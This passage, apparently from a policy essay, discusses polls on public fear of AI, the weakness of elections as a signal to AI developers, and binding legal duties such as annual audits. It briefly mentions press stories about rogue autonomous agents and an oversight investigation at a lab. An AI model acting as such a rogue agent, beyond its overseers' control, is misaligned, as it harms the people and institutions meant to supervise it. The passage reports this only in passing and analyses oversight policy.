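Public fears don't closely follow technical findings either. In the Quinnipiac poll, taken after a summer of stories about rogue agents, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous agents. Both fears are reasonable, but they call for different safeguards, and a poll cannot show which safeguards work. Most voters also couldn't say whether METR had enough access for its investigation at OpenAI. Respondents to Navigator's survey preferred independent experts, which suggests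 that many people know they can't judge these questions themselves.

Voters can express their views on AI developers even less precisely in elections. People who voted for Andrews in South Carolina could have been motivated by electricity bills, abortion or Trump, and a vote against a data centre affects a careful developer as much as a reckless one.

Public concern about AI can also fade. Gallup found that Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026, and they could improve again if a year passes without a publicised accident. Unless Congress overrides it, a legal duty such as Illinois's annual audit will bind developers even if voters stop paying attention.
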